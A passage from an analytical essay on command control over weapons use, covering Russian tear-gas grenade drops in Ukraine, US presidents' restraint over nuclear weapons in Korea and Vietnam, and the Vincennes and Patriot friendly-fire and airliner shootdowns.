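On 20 September 2024, five soldiers at the first position, near Illinka, heard a drone approach and then something hit the ground (OPCW, 2024). About ten minutes later, one of them went to look, smelled something pungent and left the trench with streaming eyes. The laboratories found CS in the grenade and in a dark stain on the soil next to it. One laboratory also found a very faint trace of CS ten metres away.

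The second report covers three drops in October. Plants beside one grenade contained CS, while plants 20 metres away contained none, which suggests the chemical came from the grenade rather than from general contamination. On 12 October, the men at Illinka had been under shellfire since morning when one smelled something like pepper and felt his eyes burn. He gave the alarm, and they put on masks and moved through an outside passage to another dugout (OPCW (2025)).

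The clearest link between the gas and a drone comes from Mariivka on 28 February 2025. A border guard intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone, and the head of the post shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. It came down and burned. Soldiers who put out the fire saw two grenades with the wreckage. Laboratories later found CS in both grenades and a very low level of it on the drone's frame (OPCW, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit*, 2025).

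These results show what was in the grenades, but they are weaker evidence of who used them. Ukrainian investigators, not OPCW inspectors, collected the samples, sometimes days after the attack. The inspectors interviewed witnesses, checked the seals and video recordings, and judged that the Ukrainians had followed proper procedures. They did not say who had dropped the grenades, which the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* pointed out about the second report.

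Ukraine made that attribution itself, in a 79-page report that became public in November 2026. Its investigators concluded, partly from a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, that Russian troops had dropped the September grenade from a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone. The OPCW again found that the Ukrainians had handled the evidence to its standards, but it made no independent finding about who was responsible, as Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) points out.

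### Russia's denial

Russia denies the accusations. Azar Dzhioev, its deputy envoy to the OPCW, said on 25 November that Russia's accusers had falsified facts and offered neither proof nor a plausible explanation for any of the incidents (the Russian news site Lenta.ru, *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия*, 2026). Moscow's envoy claimed that Ukraine's report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russian diplomats had earlier objected that a request for technical assistance does not entitle the OPCW to interview witnesses or investigate, the Russian state news agency TASS reported.

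Russia also accuses Ukraine of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2026 it told the OPCW that smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, had turned up at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region (Российская газета's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026)). The United States had accused Russian forces of using the same chemical in 2024. Ukraine says its troops use no riot-control agents.

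The complaint about the Telegram video deserves an answer, but the other evidence does not depend on the video. That evidence includes the laboratory results and a grenade from September with Cyrillic markings. The same number, 862-2-24, appears on the September grenade, from Illinka, and on one from Mariivka in October, which suggests a regular supply. A Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, also claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers (University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*). Together, this evidence makes Russian use very likely. The total of 14,000 is less certain because it is still Ukraine's own count.

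### When a commander ignores the treaty

On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, who commands Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect in gas attacks near Illinka and Mariivka. They allege that Popov planned and ordered the attacks, and that his troops dropped at least seven grenades between September 2024 and January 2025. In September 2026 they had sent to court a case against nine Russian servicemen over at least 14 attacks in the Kharkiv region, which injured seven Ukrainian soldiers (24 Канал's *В суд передано дело в отношении 9 оккупантов, применивших химическое оружие* (2026)). No court has convicted Popov, and Ukraine may never take him into custody.

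Popov probably did not act outside his superiors' control. A colonel can order a drop, but he does not run the factories and depots that supply the grenades. If even a modest share of Ukraine's 14,000 reports is accurate, officers well above the regiments must have known of the practice and let it continue.

Ford's order and the Convention are meant to prevent the same act. The order requires an American commander to get the president's approval before anyone uses the gas, while the Convention binds the state and relies on its government to restrain its own forces. If the government does not, other countries can only respond afterwards. They need samples from a trench under fire, a record of everyone who handled them, and a way to reach the people responsible. Nearly 26 months passed between the drop at Illinka and the first investigation to attribute an attack to the Russian military.

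The rule still has some effect. In 1965 American officials openly defended tear gas as a humane weapon, while Russian officials in 2026 deny using it, presumably because they do not think they could defend it. Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia also failed, for the third time in a row, to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council (Kohanets, in *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028*). But these consequences fall on diplomats and hardly affect a regimental commander. In March 2026 the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW put the number of incidents at just over 12,500. By November the count had risen by roughly 1,500.

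## Nuclear weapons: requests for wider use that presidents refused

American crews dropped the first two atomic bombs under a standing order that let commanders in the Pacific choose the dates and told them to drop more as soon as the bombs were ready. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, President Truman forbade the army to use another without his express authority. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, but American officers and officials proposed doing so in Korea, at Dien Bien Phu and in Vietnam. The proposed targets were usually troops, airfields or supply lines, in wars far smaller than the one with the Soviet Union for which the stockpile was intended. Presidents turned down most of these proposals, but in 1953 President Eisenhower himself wanted to use the bomb, and some of his generals had doubts.

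### Civilian custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The armed forces could receive material or finished weapons only when the president directed the Commission to deliver them, according to the *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), printed in the government's documentary series Foreign Relations of the United States. Truman set up a committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman to advise him. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), from the same series, records that he wanted its advice before deciding to use atomic weapons or moving them into position.

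Custody was a physical control as well as a legal one, because the core of an early bomb was a separate part. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) shows that in July 1950 Truman sent B-29s to Britain and Guam with bombs that were complete except for their cores, which stayed in the United States. Nobody at those bases could therefore have launched a nuclear attack, with or without orders.

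### Korea

On 25 June 1950, at the start of the Korean War, Truman asked the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion by their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. In July, MacArthur told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered North Korea.

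Chinese troops attacked in force in November. Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration and that the commander in the field would be in charge of it. The White House hurried to correct him, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. Dingman found that MacArthur, despite his reputation for wanting to use the bomb, advised postponing any nuclear decision in December and would not even consider stationing weapons nearby to cover a retreat in January. Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Tokyo and now commanded the nuclear bombers, also opposed using nuclear weapons in Korea.

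Truman came closest to using atomic weapons in the Korean War in April 1951, when he transferred nine complete bombs to the air force and sent them to Guam with bombers. He told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that Soviet and Chinese forces might be about to attack, but that he was not giving the air force permission to drop the bombs. Dingman finds that Truman described a more alarming threat than the intelligence reports of the time did, and argues that the deployment also helped him win the Joint Chiefs' support for dismissing MacArthur. Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur, received qualified authority to retaliate with atomic strikes if a major air attack came from outside Korea. No such attack came, and the bombs returned to the United States in June.

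Truman refused to approve a nuclear strike on at least one specific target, a dam on the Yalu River, according to a later account by Dean Rusk quoted in Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). Vandenberg had dropped the largest American conventional bomb on the dam and made only a small scar. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would break it.

Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was much more willing. On 11 February he heard that enemy troops had packed the area around Kaesong, about 28 square miles that both sides had left alone for the sake of armistice talks. He suggested using tactical atomic weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, and called Kaesong a good target for them. He was prepared to widen the war, but he wanted to make that decision himself. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council*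 (1953) also shows him refusing to let Mark Clark, his commander in Korea, bomb Manchurian airfields whenever Clark thought an attack was imminent.

The army's chief of staff, Lawton Collins, said in March that he doubted nuclear weapons would do much good, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*. Communist troops had dug in along a 150-mile front, and tests a week earlier had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. Collins argued that the Americans, who brought in their supplies through the ports of Pusan and Inchon, were much better targets than the enemy.

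Eisenhower repeatedly raised the idea of using atomic weapons in Korea. On 31 March he conceded that Korea had few good tactical targets but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, although Dulles acknowledged that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being (*Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1953). In May Eisenhower suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against the enemy's dugouts, according to another U.S. State Department record.

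On 20 May 1953 the Joint Chiefs told Eisenhower that a bigger effort would mean expanding the war beyond Korea and using the atomic bomb. The National Security Council adopted their plan as a "general guide" in case the truce talks failed and the government decided to seek a military victory, with May 1954 as a possible starting date. The plan went unused because the armistice came in July 1953, not because anyone had refused it.

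### Dien Bien Phu

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, Vietnam's communist forces, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in north-western Vietnam. On 25 March army planners in Washington finished a study that concluded atomic weapons could relieve the garrison. Ridgway, by then the army's chief of staff, had the study shelved, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*. Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was more open to using them. In early April he sent word to Dulles that a Pentagon study group thought three tactical weapons would be enough, The New York Review of Books reports. At the end of April the National Security Council's planning staff was still discussing whether to use a "new weapon" on military targets in Vietnam.

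Eisenhower rejected the proposal as too destructive, according to the National Park Service. He had no American army in the field to rescue in 1954, so the change from the previous spring may be less sharp than it seems.

Dulles may have made an offer of his own. Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Dulles asked him in April whether France would like two atomic bombs. The historian Fred Logevall, quoted in the BBC's *Dien Bien Phu*, thinks Dulles at least raised the possibility in general terms. Bidault declined because bombs powerful enough to break the siege would also have destroyed the garrison, which surrendered on 7 May.

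Four years later, during a crisis over Taiwan, Eisenhower overruled air force commanders who wanted to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the strait, according to declassified air force documents reported by The New York Sun.

### Fracture Jaw

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops gathered around Khe Sanh, a Marine base just south of the border with North Vietnam, and President Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, warned Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that someone would bring up using tactical nuclear weapons if the situation at the base became desperate. Wheeler asked William Westmoreland and Ulysses Sharp, the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific, whether the area had suitable targets. Sharp replied that a group on Okinawa already had a plan "well underway",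 codenamed Fracture Jaw.

Milonopoulos (2018) traces the episode through declassified cables in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*. None of the commanders was asking to use the weapons immediately. Sharp considered their use a very remote possibility, and Westmoreland wrote that the present situation should not require them. But Westmoreland added that if the situation near the border changed dramatically, nuclear weapons or chemical agents would be candidates for use against massed troops.

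On 2 February Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson only that he wanted to avoid a crisis in which commanders would ask for nuclear weapons. Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening, but the planning continued, and on 7 February Sharp judged the plan ready to carry out. The plan then began to leak, and Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running against Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for tactical nuclear weapons. Another senator wrote to Rusk about rumours of nuclear specialists in Vietnam. Johnson was furious and sent word to shut the project down. On 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all planning.

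The commanders obeyed at once. They had no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam, and Rostow reminded Johnson that moving any there would have required presidential authority. Johnson had much less control over the planning than over the weapons. He stopped a plan, not a formal request, and he learned how far it had gone largely because politicians and reporters were talking about it.

### Coded locks and advance delegation

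During the 1950s Eisenhower moved most of the stockpile from civilian custody to the armed forces so that they could respond quickly to a Soviet attack. At some European bases, allied pilots sat on alert in aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorized take-off. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* points out that, before engineers added safeguards, officers might have been able to use weapons without a presidential order.

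In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. Soldiers cannot arm a locked weapon without a code, which higher headquarters release only when they pass on an order to fire. Some early versions were ordinary combination locks, while later electronic ones can disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Soldiers can therefore hold a weapon they cannot use, much as bomber crews in 1950 had bombs without cores. The navy kept such locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War, partly because a submarine might lose contact before receiving a code.

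Eisenhower also worried that if a Soviet attack killed him or cut his communications, commanders might not reach anyone with the authority to order a reply in time. From the mid-1950s he therefore authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his instructions to top commanders to late 1959. The Archive, a research institute in Washington, had been requesting the text of the instructions since 1993 and obtained it only in 2001. Burr (2001) published it.

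A February 1957 draft of these instructions, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, against only the necessary military targets, and required an immediate report to the president. The 1959 text mainly provided for an attack on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The newspaper adds that Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions in force.

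Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence over American territory, and later supported broader instructions covering other kinds of attack, the National Security Archive reports. He also worried that senior commanders would pass the authority down without asking him, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. So presidents kept the decision to themselves in small wars, where they had time to think, but delegated it for attacks in which they expected to have only minutes to decide or to be out of contact.

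### Why nobody used them

If central authority was the main reason, requests should have come from below and stopped at the president, as roughly happened with Fracture Jaw and the Yalu dam. But central authority only determines who decides, and sometimes the president or his aides were the ones considering nuclear use. Eisenhower had full authority in 1953 and was looking for a way to use the bomb. In 1969 Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a secret plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes along its supply route. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests.

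Tannenwald explains such restraint by a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. If that is correct, we would expect leaders to mention the taboo when they discuss the bomb, and some to reject the bomb without weighing the consequences. Both happened. Dulles complained that the taboo was an obstacle, which is good evidence because he had good reason to want it gone. Robert McNamara, Johnson's secretary of defence, later insisted that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam was not "morally acceptable".

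In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would have only conventional effects on the target. The planners opposed all the weapons, even when the explosion would take place in the United States, so worry about blast or fallout in Vietnam can hardly explain their opposition.

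The rival explanation is that leaders acted out of self-interest, because they feared retaliation or thought the weapons would not work well enough. An article in War on the Rocks argues that deterrence kept the Cold War non-nuclear because the risks of a strike always outweighed its benefits. Tannenwald tests this with wars against enemies who had no nuclear weapons, but such an enemy can have a powerful ally. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" on 20 May 1953 was that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan's almost defenceless cities. Tannenwald thinks Eisenhower and Dulles worried far more about the taboo and public opinion, which probably gives this fear too little weight.

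Self-interest explains less about Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons there. Leaders worried about a wider war with China, but both political and military leaders thought tactical nuclear weapons would be useful if the war expanded, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*. Military doubts and fear of the Soviet Union seem to have mattered most in Korea, while the taboo against using nuclear weapons seems to have mattered more in Vietnam. In both wars, authority over nuclear weapons was centralized, so a president's reluctance was enough to prevent their use.

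### Weapons too cheap and numerous to hold at the top

A president can personally decide what happens to nine bombs, but no head of state could have approved each of the 14,000 uses of gas munitions that Ukraine has counted. If central authority limited the use of nuclear weapons, cheap weapons should spread to new targets as lower-ranking commanders gain the authority to approve their use. Tear gas did so once the Joint Chiefs left decisions about it to Westmoreland. Engineers could add a code or a geographical limit to a drone's software at little cost. But a commander whose radio link keeps failing has the same reason to loosen control that Eisenhower had, and some forces now let drones finish an attack on their own when the link drops.

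A taboo needs no locks or custody, so it could in principle restrain any number of weapons, but it does need a line that everyone can recognise. Cohen's audience could reject every nuclear explosion, whatever its target, whereas a drone that strikes an ambulance may be identical to one that strikes a tank. Soldiers also use drones every day, so there is no long record of non-use to protect. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw a clearer line than a general demand for care. But Tannenwald warns that a taboo on one weapon can make others look acceptable by comparison. In Vietnam, the United States used no nuclear weapons but dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

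Self-interest gives armies the least reason to limit their use of cheap weapons. A single drone strike is too small to start a world war, and wasting a drone on a poor target does not use up a scarce stockpile. If this explanation is right, armies will keep trying such weapons on new targets as long as the strikes seem useful, and will hold back mainly when the enemy can do the same to them.

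## Air defences that shot down an airliner and friendly aircraft: Vincennes and Patriot

An air-defence crew may have a minute or two to decide whether to fire, whereas presidents had days or weeks to refuse a nuclear strike. The crew must rely on rules that commanders wrote for a particular enemy and place. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The navy had developed the ship's Aegis combat system to protect fleets from massed attack on the open ocean. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries deployed to stop ballistic missiles shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

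The Patriot shootdowns are a fair warning against trusting computers. The Vincennes is often cited as the same warning, but the ship's computer had the right data, and the crew relied instead on what they told one another.

### What the attack on the Stark changed

Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988, and both attacked ships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark, which was patrolling in international waters. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the crew never fired a shot. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with most of its opinions blacked out, gives a minute-by-minute account of the crew's actions. The captain had known for nearly an hour that the aircraft was heading south. At about 9.03 p.m., when it was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to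 send it the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The first warning went out at about 9.08, after the pilot had fired his first missile. By then the technician who ran the ship's close-range defensive gun had gone to the toilet, and the second-in-command was sitting in the weapons officer's seat.

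The rules of engagement gave a captain the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect the ship, and included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that the Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The investigators accused the captain, Glenn Brindel, of "laxness", and the navy let him resign.

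A few days after the attack on the Stark, the admiral in charge in the Gulf said that his ships were on heightened alert but that the rules were unchanged (The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987)). Commanders later received revised rules. Their text is not in the public record, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the following year that they clarified commanders' authority to act against hostile intent and stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The old rules had already allowed this, so the main change was probably one of emphasis, but it still mattered because captains had just seen what happened to an officer who waited.

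In September 1987 the United States told airlines that aircraft over the Gulf should monitor the distress frequencies, and that a pilot who ignored a warship's call could be at risk. An airliner's safety therefore depended partly on whether its pilot heard and answered the navy.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Aegis links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles, and can track many aircraft at once. Crowe pointed out that no one had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. He defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because Iran had Silkworm missiles on shore, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch. That was a good reason, but the deployment put the ship under very crowded airspace. Civil air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and about 1,775 airline flights passed through a single control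 centre in one week. To tell hostile aircraft from others, the navy relied on tools it had designed mainly for the open ocean. The Vincennes had also left San Diego at short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the force in the Gulf.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Its crew said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had entered Iranian waters. At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight's route led almost straight over the ship.

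Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Distances in this table are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aircraft's actual position | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
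| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Send the first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Report a military code and an F-14 fighter; begin warnings on the civilian distress frequency |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Hold fire; some operators say it is descending |
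| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Keep reporting that it is losing height |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launch two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was inside its airway, about three miles from the centreline. The ship's crew reported afterwards that they had fired at an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The airliner's true speed was about 380 knots, and it did not descend through 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

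On the day of the shooting, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library (1988)). In August the Pentagon admitted the mistake and cleared Captain Will Rogers and his crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent the Mode III code that the control tower had assigned to it, and Aegis recorded no other code from it. But one operator had a separate query unit, which picked up replies only from a distance that he set by hand. He had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas airport when the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He saw a Mode II code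 that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14 to the whole room. Fogarty's team thought the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. At least four men believed the aircraft was coming down. Fogarty suggested that the man who called out the figures might have misread his screen, or that others might have heard the distance, which was falling, and taken it for the altitude. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment." They thought that once the men were sure they faced an attacking F-14, they unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief.

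The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. His adviser on air defence had the correct figure on a small display at his own seat but did not check it, and later testified that he had relied on people he knew to be dependable. Meanwhile, the men reading out the radio warnings told the aircraft it was at 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

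On the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, two sailors recognised the aircraft as a regular Iran Air flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge, but he did not remember being told. The frigate's captain also judged the aircraft harmless, partly because an F-14 was a poor weapon against ships.

Rogers radioed Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the force from a ship in Bahrain, for a second opinion. Less agreed that Rogers could fire if he warned the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data link to the Vincennes, so he had to rely on Rogers's crew, who told him the aircraft was an F-14.

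### Would correct reports have saved the airliner?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it probably made no difference. Even without the F-14 report, the crew would have assumed that the unidentified aircraft was hostile. It had left a military airfield during a gunfight, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer. An attacker might also send a civilian code as a disguise.

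Rogers's own conduct supports Crist. He had told Less that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship detected no fighter radar. He was evidently still weighing whether to fire, and an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting only a civilian code would have given him another reason to wait.

If Crowe was right, though, even a perfect crew would have fired, so the problem went beyond the crew's mistakes. Several of the signs that Crowe listed were weak evidence. Airliners had no equipment to detect a warship's fire-control radar, so the pilot could not react when the crew aimed it at him. He could not hear the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control just after take-off to monitor the civilian one. Even if he heard a warning, it was not clear which aircraft it was for. An airliner was therefore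 about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so the silence should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

The crews' own experience may have misled them too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. A crew could easily come to expect an Iranian warplane whenever they challenged an aircraft, even though more than a thousand airliners flew in the region each week.

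Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, having the query unit automatically follow the aircraft the operator had selected, and holding exercises with simulated airliners. He also recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station. According to MIT Technology Review, its computer sorts the objects the radar tracks by type and shows them as icons on a screen. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, classes both Patriot and Aegis as human-supervised autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He explains that both have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle, in which the computer selects and engages targets unless an operator overrides it.

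In 2003 the Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no general task of defending against aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

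At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just started to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified objects as anti-radiation missiles by how they flew and their failure to answer a transponder query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile in service around the world, and a descending jet with a silent transponder met them. The Patriot crew saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

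Several safeguards had failed at once. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The Patriot battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but no one had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The aircraft's approved route home did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

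The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The British inquiry thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. It also suspected that the poor links had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. Without the missing equipment, there was also no one who could have told the crew to hold fire.

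US Central Command found that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense", and that no one had been negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot had classified one of the two jets as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so White's must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret, and its public summary does not say whether a person or the computer launched the missile that hit White's jet. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

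The summary describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles towards the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board reckoned that the 60 or so batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. One mistake per million sightings would be enough to cause a few wrongful engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of 11. As in the earlier base-rate example, a tiny error rate still made a large share of the shots wrong because real targets were so rare.

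### Software, trust and rules

Patriot had the clearer software fault. Its computer correctly applied its criteria for identifying missiles, but those criteria were too broad for the war it was in. The British inquiry said they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, but its query unit did not follow the aircraft and its large screens did not show altitude. These weaknesses would matter little in mid-ocean, but they were serious next to an airport that airliners shared with fighters.

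The Patriot crew trusted the display, as the army had trained them to do. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It would be unfair to call them gullible, because they did query the transponder and nothing else in front of them contradicted the icon. Telling such a crew to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they had a second source to consult. The Vincennes crew had a second source in the ship's display, but the men who mattered most did not look at it.

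Both sets of rules relaxed the normal demand for certainty in self-defence, and both relied on signs that fitted innocent aircraft as well as the expected attacker. A Patriot battery with no general air-defence role could therefore still shoot down an aircraft if its computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. The British inquiry named the Patriot rules as a contributory cause. Fogarty's decision to leave the Gulf rules unchanged is harder to defend, especially if Crowe was right that a well-informed captain would also have fired.

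The choice of remedy depends on which cause mattered most. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Work thinks the Vincennes needed better automation, because its officers were overloaded and software that combined the data might have prevented the disaster. He is probably right that a computer would not have misread the aircraft as descending. But if engineers had also programmed it to treat any unresponsive aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile, it would have fired sooner than Rogers, who had some doubts.

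### Hesitation also kills

The strongest argument for firing quickly is the attack on the USS Stark, whose officers gave an approaching fighter the benefit of the doubt. Patriot's speed also saved lives in 2003, when its crews engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles and none caused damage or deaths. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some crew-supervised defences from senior review for much the same reason.

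A simple calculation shows how sure a captain would need to be that an aircraft is attacking before he fires. Suppose that an attack would succeed if he waited, that firing would certainly stop it, and that he wants as few people as possible to die. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, *S* the number of sailors an attack would kill, and *A* the number of people on board if it is an airliner. On average, waiting would kill *pS* sailors and firing would kill (1 − *p*)*A* people on an airliner, so he should fire only if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *S*). With 290 people on the airliner and 37 sailors at risk, as many as died on the Stark, he would have to be about 89% sure. If the attack would kill 290 sailors, 50% would be enough. The law of war does not use this formula, and no captain could fill in the numbers in a minute. But the calculation shows why an instruction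 to protect the ship is incomplete, since it mentions only one of the two groups who may die.

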